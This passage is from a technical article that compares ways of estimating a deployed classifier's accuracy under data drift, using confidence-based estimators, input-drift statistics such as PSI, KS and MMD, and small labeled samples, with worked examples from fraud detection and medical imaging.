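The coin tosses also provide a margin of error. The number of right answers follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the total from coins with different weights. If the tosses are independent, the standard deviation of the batch's accuracy is

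$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(1-c_i)}$$

For the five payments this is 0.18, so the estimate is nearly useless. For 500 payments with the same mix of scores it is about 0.018, which gives a 95% interval from 74.5% to 81.5%. In simulations with 100 to 500 answers per batch, such intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, but the bands in NannyML's software were far too wide.

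The simulated answers were independent, but real answers may share a cause of error, as with the borderline parts under a new camera setting. If the errors on any two payments had a correlation of only 0.01, the interval for 500 payments would widen to about 70% to 86%.

### From accuracy to precision

Accuracy is a poor indicator when fraud is rare. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends the same reasoning to precision, the false-positive rate and any other indicator based on counts of right and wrong answers. NannyML's software included CBPE by 2022, when *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* used it to estimate classification quality without true labels. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues later supplied the proofs in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (2025), again with two NannyML employees among the four researchers.

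The developers first use labeled data to calibrate the fraud scores. The monitor then separates new payments into flagged and approved ones, and adds up their scores *p* to get the expected numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN):

$$\widehat{TP} = \sum_{\text{flagged}} p_i \qquad \widehat{FP} = \sum_{\text{flagged}} (1-p_i) \qquad \widehat{FN} = \sum_{\text{approved}} p_i \qquad \widehat{TN} = \sum_{\text{approved}} (1-p_i)$$

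For the five payments, this gives 2.3 frauds caught, 0.7 false positives, 0.4 missed frauds and 1.6 genuine payments approved. Estimated precision is 2.3/3, or 0.77. The estimated false-positive rate is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.6), or 0.30. Recall, the share of all frauds that the classifier catches, is 2.3/(2.3 + 0.4), or 0.85.

Dividing expected counts is exact for precision, because the number of flagged payments is known, but only approximate for recall and the false-positive rate, because the number of frauds is uncertain. Working through every possible combination of outcomes gives an expected recall of 0.87 instead of 0.85. The difference quickly becomes negligible as batches grow, averaging less than 0.001 in simulations with batches of 100.

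The accuracy of all these figures depends on the accuracy of the scores. Suppose the three flagged payments are really fraudulent with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Expected precision is then 1.8/3, or 0.60, and expected accuracy is 0.68, but the monitor still shows 0.77 for precision and 0.78 for accuracy.

### How large the error can be

The error of the accuracy estimate is simply average confidence minus accuracy. Sorting the answers into the bins of the expected calibration error (ECE) shows where it comes from:

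$$\hat{A} - A = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

The ECE has the same terms but makes each gap positive before adding it. A sum cannot be larger than the sum of its terms' absolute values, so

$$|\hat{A} - A| \le \mathrm{ECE}$$

The estimate's error equals the ECE when every gap has the same sign. In the five-payment example, three scores are too high by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 and none is too low, so both the error and the ECE are 0.5/5, or 0.10. Gaps with opposite signs cancel, as in the earlier example with 200 answers, so the estimate can be accurate even for a badly calibrated model.

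This limit is much looser for precision, where the error can be as large as the ECE divided by the share of payments flagged. In the bank's day of 100,000 payments, the model flagged 500, of which 150 were fraudulent. Suppose every flagged payment's score is 0.3 too high, for an average of 0.6, and the approved payments are perfectly calibrated. The monitor then estimates precision at 60%, twice the true 30%. But flagged payments are only 0.5% of the total, so the ECE is just 0.0015 and the accuracy estimate is off by 0.15 percentage points. A bank that checked only the overall ECE would think the model almost perfectly calibrated.

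### Correcting a model that is not calibrated

Neural networks are often overconfident even before the data change. Difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, allows for this. Its simple form measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy on old, labeled data and assumes that the gap will stay the same:

$$\hat{A}_{\mathrm{DoC}} = A_{\text{old}} - (\bar{c}_{\text{old}} - \bar{c}_{\text{new}})$$

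If the classifier had an accuracy of 90% and an average confidence of 95% on the old data, and its average confidence in July is 88%, DoC subtracts the old gap of 5 points and estimates an accuracy of 83% for July. This correction is more accurate than plain average confidence whenever the new gap has the same direction as the old one and is more than half its size. If the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, for example, DoC is off by 1 point and average confidence by 4. Kivimäki and colleagues write that the correction can do better than average confidence only if the miscalibration grows, which is too strict.

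The full version of DoC replaces the subtraction with a regression. Engineers make many distorted copies of the labeled data, measure how far confidence and accuracy fall on each, and fit a formula that predicts accuracy from the change in confidence. The formula might show that accuracy usually falls twice as much as confidence. As with robust training, this depends on the engineers having thought of the right distortions.

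Average thresholded confidence (ATC), by Garg and colleagues (2022), uses confidence only to rank answers. The engineer sets a threshold on labeled data so that the share of answers with confidence below it equals the error rate. If 10% of the labeled answers were wrong and 10% had a confidence below 0.72, the threshold is 0.72. If 16% of July's answers fall below 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

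ATC can exaggerate a decline in accuracy. Suppose drift moves 6% of a calibrated classifier's answers from a confidence of 0.95 to 0.65. Accuracy falls by 0.06 × 0.30, or 1.8 points, but ATC's estimate falls by 6 points because those answers are now below its threshold and it counts them all as errors. In simulations with calibrated scores, Kivimäki and colleagues found that ATC increasingly underestimated accuracy as the drift grew, while average confidence remained an accurate estimate.

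The two original studies reached different conclusions about whether to calibrate a model before estimating its accuracy. Guillory and colleagues found that average confidence worked better without temperature scaling, but Garg and colleagues found that calibration improved nearly every estimate. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect that the conflict stems from how well calibrated the models were, which neither group reported.

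### Tests on simulated data and real tables

Kivimäki and colleagues compared average confidence, the simple form of DoC and ATC on seven kinds of classifier, using computer-generated data with two input features. A fifth of the training cases were hard to classify, and the researchers raised this share in steps to 60% in the test data without changing the relation between input and label. They drew 1,000 batches of 500 answers at each step.

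In a scenario where a straight line separated the classes, the accuracy estimates after calibration were off by a mean of 1.3 percentage points for average confidence, 1.6 for DoC and 4.9 for ATC. Accuracy in a batch of 500 varies by about a point by chance, so the first two were close to the best possible result. Calibration made a large difference for some models. The accuracy of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, fell by 3 points during the test. By the end, its raw average confidence was off by 6.8 points, too large an error to detect a 3-point fall, while its calibrated average confidence was off by only 1.1.

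The other scenario had two circular boundaries, and average confidence estimated accuracy poorly for logistic regression, which can only draw a straight line. Calibration on the original data had reduced this model's calibration error to 0.1%. When the share of hard cases reached 60%, its accuracy had fallen from 80% to 52%, and average confidence was off by 27 points. In the same test, the accuracy of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, fell from 92% to 87%, and its estimate was off by 1 point.

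Logistic regression must have been predicting "no" for practically every case, because its accuracy exactly matched the share of negative cases, which was 80% in the original data and 52% in the most shifted data. Its confidence of about 80% was correct for the original mixture of cases, but the model could not tell those cases apart, so its confidence barely moved when the mixture changed. Covariate shift can therefore ruin calibration even though each case is as likely to be positive as before.

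For a test on real data, Kivimäki and colleagues trained XGBoost on eight datasets from TableShift, a collection for testing classifiers under changing conditions. On new data from the original source, the average error in estimated accuracy was below half a point for every dataset. On data from changed conditions, it was below 4 points for six of the eight. Kivimäki and colleagues call these figures mean absolute errors, but some are as low as 0.01 points, which is impossible for batches of 500. The figures are probably averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, so they measure bias, not how far off a single week's estimate would be.

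The worst failure was on ASSISTments, data from an online tutoring system. Accuracy fell from 94% to 59%, while the estimate stayed at about 90%. The estimate was off by 31.6 points, almost the maximum that the inequality allows for a calibration error of 31.9 points. On College Scorecard, a dataset about American colleges, the calibration error was 3.5 points, but the accuracy estimate was off by only 0.05 because overconfidence and underconfidence canceled. The precision estimate was less accurate, with an error of 2.8 points. For a model that predicts hypertension, the estimate was off by 6 points for accuracy and 11 for precision.

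It is unclear how much these failures count against the method. Kivimäki and colleagues first rejected TableShift because all its datasets contain concept drift, which their theory assumes is absent. They later used it because they had no better benchmark, and noted that the type of shift in each dataset is unknown. An operator whose data have changed does not know the type of shift either.

### Recalibrating for the new mix of inputs

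If a change in the mix of inputs ruins the calibration, one remedy is to calibrate again for the new mix. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, call their version probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE). They train a second classifier *h* to tell new inputs from old ones and use its output to give each old, labeled case a weight:

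$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}} \cdot \frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}$$

Here *h(x)* is the estimated probability that input *x* comes from the new data. With equal numbers of old and new payments, an old hotel booking with *h(x)* = 0.75 gets a weight of 3, because such bookings are now three times as common. The monitor recalibrates the fraud scores on the weighted cases and then applies CBPE.

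In tests on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models, all using US census data, PAPE gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1 (a combination of precision and recall) and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Three of the four researchers (Białek and colleagues) are affiliated with NannyML. The method cannot provide information about inputs that never occurred in the labeled data, because it has no examples of them to weight.

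An older alternative, importance weighting, skips the recalibration and computes accuracy directly on the weighted old cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such estimators commonly assume that the relation between input and answer stays the same. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) relaxes this assumption somewhat with a method for cases where class frequencies and some of the inputs change together.

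### When some classes are rare

Critics object that a model can be well calibrated overall and still badly wrong about rare classes, as in the example of the bank's 500 flagged payments. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that models trained on imbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. Applying a single correction to all answers can make overall confidence match overall accuracy without fixing either error.

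Suppose a model answers "common" 900 times, with 95% confidence and 93% accuracy, and "rare" 100 times, with 60% confidence and 78% accuracy. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 91.5%. If the model later gives the two answers equally often, with the same confidence and accuracy for each, average confidence drops to 77.5% but accuracy drops only to 85.5%, so average confidence underestimates accuracy by 8 points.

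Li and colleagues answer the objection with class-wise calibration, which fits a separate correction for each class the model predicts. In temperature scaling, for example, class *j* gets its own temperature *T_j*, chosen so that average confidence in the *N_j* labeled cases that the model assigned to that class equals their accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,\hat{y}_i = j} c_i(T_j) = \mathrm{acc}_j$$

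For each class, class-wise DoC subtracts a separate gap and class-wise ATC uses a separate threshold. For the bank, subtracting 0.3 from the scores of flagged payments alone would lower the estimated precision from 60% to the correct 30%. This requires labels from investigated alerts, which arrive first. Temperature scaling could not make this correction because it cannot move scores across 0.5.

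The researchers built these methods into a tool called MOVAL and tested it on three image-classification tasks. Two used CIFAR, a collection of small photographs in 10 or 100 classes. In the training set for each, the most common class had 100 times as many pictures as the rarest, and the researchers applied 95 artificial corruptions to the test pictures. For the third task, they trained a model to classify skin lesions using one collection of images and tested it on seven collections from other institutions.

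The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the probability of the predicted class is used as confidence. The number before each arrow is the error with one correction for all classes, and the number after it is the error with a separate correction for each class.

| Estimator | CIFAR, 10 classes | CIFAR, 100 classes | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
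| Raw average confidence | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 6.5 → 7.1 | 6.1 → 5.8 | 11.0 → 11.1 |
| DoC (simple form) | 11.7 → 10.9 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 15.3 → 15.1 |
| ATC | 4.1 → 3.5 | 4.2 → 3.9 | 8.3 → 6.0 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 5.0 → 2.8 | 2.7 → 2.2 | 6.9 → 4.7 |
| MOVAL's combination of three estimators | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Class-wise calibration reduced the average error from 6.64 to 5.81 points across the four basic estimators, four ways of computing confidence and all 197 test sets. Most of the gain came from the two estimators that use ATC. The average is also weak evidence about hospital data, because 190 of the 197 test sets are corrupted CIFAR pictures. The result in the last row is more impressive for skin lesions, where the combined estimate was off by 3.9 points, against 6.9 for the best existing method. But Li and colleagues used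 different combinations for different tasks and indicators, so an operator with a new task would still have to work out which one to use.

ATC did best here and worst in the simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues. One likely reason is that the image models were overconfident. Their confidence fell too little when their accuracy fell, and ATC's tendency to exaggerate a decline would have partly offset this. The classifiers in the simulations were calibrated, so there was no such error to offset.

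Class-wise calibration only partly answers the objection. When the 10-class CIFAR test contained only the two rarest classes, it reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still far too large to be useful. Across the three tasks, it reduced the error in estimating precision from 31.2 to 27.0 points. Li and colleagues advise against relying on MOVAL alone where precision matters most, for example where a false positive leads to an unnecessary biopsy. Calibrating the CIFAR models on balanced data with plenty of examples of every class also made the tests easier. Li and colleagues recommend about 60 labeled examples per class or, where some classes are too rare, a shared correction for groups of similar classes.

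The gains were larger in segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every point in a scan. Most points are background, which doctors care about least, so a single correction mostly fits the background. Separate corrections reduced the error in estimated F1 from 15.4 to 4.7 points across prostate and brain scans, and from 12.9 to 4.7 points in heart scans.

### What each estimator assumes

Every label-free estimate needs the kind of assumption that Deng proved unavoidable, and *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) makes the same point. The assumption differs from method to method.

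| Estimator | Labeled data needed in advance | What must hold for the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Enough to calibrate the model | Average confidence equals accuracy, which calibration guarantees |
| CBPE | Enough to calibrate the model | The scores are calibrated among flagged cases and among approved cases |
| DoC, simple form | Enough to measure accuracy and average confidence | The gap between average confidence and accuracy is the same as before |
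| DoC, regression | The same, plus artificially distorted copies | Accuracy changes with confidence as it did in the distorted copies |
| ATC | Enough to set the threshold | The share of answers below the threshold still equals the error rate |
| Class-wise versions | About 60 examples per class | The estimator's usual condition holds within each predicted class |
| PAPE | Examples of every kind of input that now occurs | The relation between input and answer is the same as before |

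The margins of error for average confidence and CBPE also require independent answers. CBPE requires that the same score always lead to the same decision, which a fixed threshold ensures.

Li and colleagues set stricter conditions for MOVAL, which they designed for changes in how a hospital acquires its images, such as a new scanner. They advise users to make sure that the patients and labeling rules stay similar. The method also works best when each class is about as common as before. The bank's summer hotel bookings would break the equivalent of the patient condition, because they change who is paying rather than how the bank records payments.

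Supporters accept that calibration often gets worse when conditions change, and that no estimator in the table can detect concept drift reliably without new labels. Kivimäki and colleagues advise using confidence-based estimates only where concept drift is unlikely, and also checking the inputs if the model may receive some unlike any in its training data. With the cents-for-euros bug, for example, the classifier may make confident predictions for amounts far larger than any it was trained on, so average confidence could stay high even though the amounts are obviously wrong.

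## The case for watching the input data

A monitor can compare today's inputs with last month's before chargebacks arrive and without using the output of a model that may be failing. A check on the payment amounts would expose the cents-for-euros bug in the first batch, however high the classifier's confidence scores were.

The wait for outcomes is even longer in lending. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that lends to 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% and has to wait a year to see whether about five of them default. The paper also describes a fault that would show up in the input data. Suppose a scoring model treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk, and a new lender looks up everyone in the market for an advertising campaign. Every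 potential customer then has an extra enquiry and may look riskier, though nobody has become less likely to repay. The bank could notice the jump in enquiries within weeks.

The model's average output can hide changes in the input data. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that if one input shifts toward higher risk and another toward lower risk, the average predicted risk may stay the same. A monitor that tracks each input separately would detect both shifts.

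Input checks can also catch a fault before it causes a wrong answer. Suppose a software update leaves the merchant code blank in 5% of payments. The fraud classifier may still classify those payments correctly from the amount and country, but it would have less information left if another field failed. In hospitals, a new batch of reagent or a different analyzer can shift laboratory readings, and *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends checking incoming data and missing values as well as accuracy.

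### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is the most widely used drift statistic in credit scoring. The monitor sorts an input, such as the payment amount, into *B* bins and compares each bin's share of the new batch, *p_b*, with its share of a reference sample, *q_b*:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} (p_b - q_b)\,\ln\frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

If foreign payments rise from 10% to 20% of the total, the PSI is 0.1 × ln 2 + (−0.1) × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08. A rise to 30% gives 0.27. The cents-for-euros bug would be much easier to spot. If it pushed 99% of amounts into the highest of ten equally filled bins and spread the rest evenly over the other nine, the PSI would be about 6.

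Lewis, who named the index, suggested in 1994 that a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 needs investigation, and a higher value may mean the bank has to rebuild its model. Others use a threshold of 0.2, including *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI. None of these thresholds accounts for batch size.

Batch size matters because the PSI cannot be negative. The difference *p_b* − *q_b* and the logarithm always have the same sign, so changes in different bins add up instead of canceling, and so do chance fluctuations. When the differences are small, ln(*p_b*/*q_b*) is close to (*p_b* − *q_b*)/*q_b*, so each bin contributes about (*p_b* − *q_b*)²/*q_b*. In a batch of *n* cases without drift, chance makes the squared difference *q_b*(1 − *q_b*)/*n* on average, and the bin therefore contributes (1 − *q_b*)/*n*. Adding up all the bins gives (*B* − 1)/*n*.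 Chance variation in a reference sample of *m* cases adds (*B* − 1)/*m*, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PSI}] \approx (B-1)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With 10 bins, a batch of 50 and a large reference sample, the expected PSI is about 0.18, just below the usual threshold of 0.2. It falls to 0.09 for a batch of 100 and 0.045 for a batch of 200.

*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the full distribution of the population stability index for an unchanged input. It is approximately (1/*n* + 1/*m*) times a chi-square variable with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples being compared and *B* is the number of bins. By this formula, the index for an unchanged input has about a 35% chance of exceeding 0.2 in a batch of 50. A monitor that checks 14 independent inputs in daily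 batches of this size would then raise a false alarm almost every day.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, simulated a million samples at each of several sizes. With 10 bins and no drift, the population stability index (PSI) reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50, 0.9% of samples of 100 and practically none of 200. They also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1, which is about what results when five bins go from 10% to 13% of the data and the other five fall to 7%. The index reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the low rate at 500 as a failure to detect the shift, but the larger samples gave more accurate estimates of the PSI. Whether a PSI of 0.1 should trigger an alarm depends on how much harm such a shift does.

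One remedy is to let the threshold depend on batch size. With 10 bins and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chi-square formula gives a threshold of about 0.34 for a batch of 50 and 0.085 for a batch of 200. Nie and colleagues used a similar rule at eBay to check that visitors to the company's experiments were spread evenly over 100 groups. In one of the two cases they describe, the check helped them find a bug.

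Potgieter and colleagues propose a different statistic, with thresholds based on how large a shift the bank is willing to tolerate. But the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, a shift of about 15 borrowers per category, from 5% to 5.15% of the total, is enough to trigger closer monitoring, though few banks would care about a change that small.

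### Tests that compare old and new data

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every possible value *z* of an input, it compares the share of reference cases at or below *z* with the share of new cases at or below *z*, and takes the largest gap:

$$D = \sup_z \bigl|F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\bigr|$$

If 60% of last month's payments were for €50 or less, compared with 48% of today's, *D* is at least 0.12. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce such a gap. Running one test per input makes a false alarm more likely, so engineers often apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 14 inputs and an overall level of 5%, each test uses a level of 0.05/14, or about 0.0036.

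With enough data, a significance test such as the KS test detects changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The probability of such a gap by chance is 0.15%, so the test raises an alarm, although the PSI is only 0.0001. A fixed PSI threshold, by contrast, causes false alarms in small batches.

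Both methods examine one input at a time and can miss a change in how inputs combine. If large payments used to come from Germany and small ones from Spain, and the two countries swap, the distributions of amounts and countries may stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole cases. It uses a similarity function κ, which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for very different ones:

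$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa}(\text{old},\text{old}) + \overline{\kappa}(\text{new},\text{new}) - 2\,\overline{\kappa}(\text{old},\text{new})$$

Each bar denotes an average over pairs of different cases. If similarity averages 0.6 within each group and 0.5 between them, the squared MMD is 0.2. The monitor checks whether that could be chance by repeatedly shuffling the old and new cases into two random groups and recalculating the value.

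A domain classifier is a model that learns to tell old data from new, like the one PAPE uses to weight cases. The engineer trains it on half the data and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed and the groups are the same size, it should be right about 50% of the time. Accuracy varies more by chance in small samples, so it has to reach about 59% on 100 test cases, but only 53% on 1,000, to be significant at the 5% level. The engineer can also look at the cases the classifier most confidently labels as new for examples of what has changed.

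### Thirty days without drift

The workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared these methods on a census dataset with 14 inputs. Each day's batch was a random sample of the reference data, so every alarm was false. In a separate test, Singh gradually increased people's ages by up to 20 years and measured the share of drift days on which each method raised an alarm. The table shows the average results of five runs. Its first row is calculated from the chi-square formula, assuming independent inputs and allowing for some error in small batches.

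| Method | False-alarm days in 30, batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 150 | Batch of 200 | Drift days detected, batch of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI above 0.2, expected by chance | 30 | 7–10 | under 1 | under 0.1 | – |
| PSI above 0.2, measured | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 84% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 46% |

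Chance explains the daily alarms at a batch size of 50, but not the 29 alarm days at 100 or the 12 at 150. Rare values may have caused those alarms. The PSI is infinite if a bin is empty, so software often replaces the zero with a small number. If a category that normally holds 1% of cases is missing from a batch and the software uses 0.01% instead of zero, that category alone adds almost 0.05 to the PSI. Singh's advice to use the PSI only for batches of more than about 200 may therefore not apply to data with fewer rare values.

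The paper's results on the Bonferroni correction are unreliable. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms but made the tests less sensitive. Yet the false-alarm counts in the tables are identical with and without it, for every test and at all ten batch sizes, and the detection results include no corrected runs. The paper also gives the corrected significance level as 0.007, when it should be 0.0036.

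Judging by the counts, both sets of runs appear to have used a stricter significance level than 5%. Without a correction, 14 independent KS tests at 5% would raise an alarm on about half of all days, but the KS runs did so on only 0.2 days in 30. MMD tests all the inputs at once and should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days at 5%, but it averaged about 0.2, which matches a level of 0.007. If they did use a stricter level, the comparison is unfair to the PSI, which had a fixed threshold and no correction for the number of inputs.

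MMD's failure to detect the age shift is more informative. Age was the only one of the 14 inputs that changed, and the other 13 diluted the difference between whole cases. Singh used the software's default similarity function, and a better one might have detected the shift.

### Earlier and later comparisons

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an early and influential comparison, simulated shifts in two collections of small images by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class. With 100 new images, the domain classifier detected 21% of the shifts and KS tests on the raw pixels detected 36%. KS tests on the class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier detected the most, 47%. With 10,000 images, the three rates were 67%, 72% and 79%. MMD detected 43% with 100 images when a neural network first compressed them, but it was too slow for the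 researchers to run on 10,000.

The success of class probabilities at detecting shift complicates the argument for monitoring inputs to avoid relying on the model. However, the probabilities don't need to be calibrated for this purpose. A model that is always overconfident can still reveal a shift if the distribution of its outputs changes.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested similar methods on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. An MMD test on compressed images and model outputs detected the first wave, with some delay, while the model's average AUROC over 14 conditions hardly changed.

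Sensitivity again depended on sample size. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, the test detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images but none of the increases with 500. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also varied with patients' age, for reasons the researchers could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase.

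Such results are hard to combine into a ranking of methods. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) points out that studies count repeated alarms differently. Some ignore every alarm after the first, while others count later alarms as false, even if the same drift is still going on.

### When drift does no harm

The main argument against input monitoring is that drift is often harmless. NannyML illustrates this with a model that predicts electricity use in a Moroccan city. The company tested the model on data from October and November, then ran it on data from December. December was colder, so the monitor raised alarms for temperature and humidity, the model's two most important inputs. But the model's prediction error stayed within its normal range. From this one month of data from one city, NannyML concludes that drift statistics should help explain a fall in performance after it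 has happened, not raise the alarm.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection more directly with two public models that diagnose chest X-rays. Just before its final layer, each model converts an image into 1,024 numbers, called the image's representation. The researchers changed these numbers only in ways that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. An MMD monitor on a compressed version of the representation raised an alarm for all six changes, while one on the outputs raised none. A monitor can therefore correctly detect a change that doesn't affect any of the model's answers.

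The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, for example by blurring or rotating them. The representation monitor raised alarms for 97% of these changes and the output monitor for 52%. The researchers then tested which signals predicted how much each change worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor. Neither of the two signals based on the representation did better than assuming the same average harm for every change. However, an MMD signal from the representation best predicted losses in AUROC, so the most useful signal depends on how harm is measured. Both models were also less accurate than the researchers had required in advance, and more accurate models might give different results.

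Whether an alarm about harmless drift is a false alarm depends on what the monitor is for. The December alarms were false if the monitor is meant to detect falling accuracy, but correct if it is meant to detect changes in the data. Even then they were not very useful, because colder weather in December is predictable. A monitor could avoid many such alarms by comparing December with the previous December, if the bank or power company has data that old.

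Defenders of input monitoring argue that drift can be worth knowing about even when accuracy has not changed. The blank merchant codes did no harm at first, but an engineer would still want to repair them. Kore and colleagues make a similar point about new diseases. A model that has never learned to recognize a disease may classify patients with that disease as normal, and a stable average score on the 14 conditions it knows would not reveal this.

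Some evidence also suggests that acting on drift alarms helps. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A monitor that did not use labels detected changes in patient demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests. Updating the model in response to drift improved its performance during the pandemic.

Watching errors instead of inputs does not remove the problem either. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors that use true labels to track a model's mistakes, after adjusting the detectors, where possible, to raise no alarms on stable data. The detectors still raised alarms under pure covariate shift, where retraining was the wrong response.

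A more serious weakness of input monitoring is that it can miss concept drift. Improving the test or threshold does not help if the inputs look the same as before.

A few true labels can help separate harmful drift from harmless drift. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the cases that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking the model's answers on those. In one of their tests, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The monitor detected the change, but the model's accuracy had not fallen. They report that this check needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. But it measures accuracy on the most unusual cases, so a bank that wants to know its model's accuracy on all payments needs to label a random sample.

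## The case for checking a sample against true labels

Solozobov tested whether a label-free monitor can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, using data on 590,540 online payments. Over five 30-day windows, Solozobov relabeled more and more fraudulent payments as genuine, until the classifier's F1 fell from 0.16 to 0.01. The monitor combined indicators of input drift, score drift and model uncertainty. In all five windows, its readings were identical to those without relabeling, as Deng's proof implies. When the inputs changed as well, the readings changed in every window.

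Supporters of the fourth view start from this weakness. Because only outcomes show whether a model is right, they would obtain true labels for a sample of predictions and use the model's confidence only to learn more from those labels.

### How many labels a check needs

Suppose a model was right 90% of the time before release, and experts now label *n* randomly chosen cases. If the model's accuracy *A* has not changed, its accuracy on the sample has a standard error of √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*). For 400 labels, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. Chance rarely moves the result by more than two standard errors, so 400 labels are enough to notice a fall of about 3 points but not a smaller one.

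Even a 3-point fall would go unnoticed about half the time, because the sample result is as likely to land above 87% as below it. The last column of the table shows how large a fall must be for a check to catch it four times out of five.

| Random labels | Standard error (points) | Smallest fall that stands out from chance | Fall caught four times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
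| 400 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3,600 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, but the number of cases the model handles hardly affects it. A random sample of 400 gives about as precise an estimate for ten million payments as for 100,000. The table treats the original 90% as exact. If that figure also came from 400 labels, the smallest noticeable fall would be about 4 points instead of 3.

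Random samples work poorly when the important cases are rare. The bank's 100,000 daily payments include 200 frauds, so a random sample of 400 payments contains 0.8 frauds on average and none about 45% of the time. The classifier missed 50 frauds among the 99,500 payments it approved, and the bank would need to label about 20,000 of those payments at random to find ten of them.

### Correcting average confidence with a few labels

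Average confidence covers every case but may be wrong, while the labels are right but few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of evidence. Applied to accuracy, their method takes the average confidence of all *N* cases and corrects it by the average error of that confidence in the *n* labeled cases:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (z_j - c_j)$$

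Here *c* is the confidence in an answer, and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose average confidence is 0.92, both overall and in the labeled sample, but only 85% of the sampled answers are right. The correction is 0.85 − 0.92 = −0.07, and the corrected estimate of accuracy is 0.92 − 0.07 = 0.85.

In this case, using the labels alone would have given the same estimate. The correction helps when the sample is unusual. If the sample contained slightly too many easy cases, its average confidence might be 0.94 and its accuracy 0.87. The estimate from the labels alone would then be 0.87, but the corrected estimate would still be 0.92 + (0.87 − 0.94) = 0.85.

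The formula is the same as the simple form of DoC, except that the gap between confidence and accuracy is measured with new labels instead of old ones. This removes the assumption that the gap has stayed the same. In a random sample, accuracy minus average confidence matches, on average, the same gap across all the data. Adding the sample's gap to the average confidence across all the data therefore gives the true accuracy on average, however wrong the confidence scores are. Survey statisticians have long used this approach, which they call the difference estimator.

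Poor uncertainty estimates therefore cause no bias, but they do cost precision. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z-c)}{n}}$$

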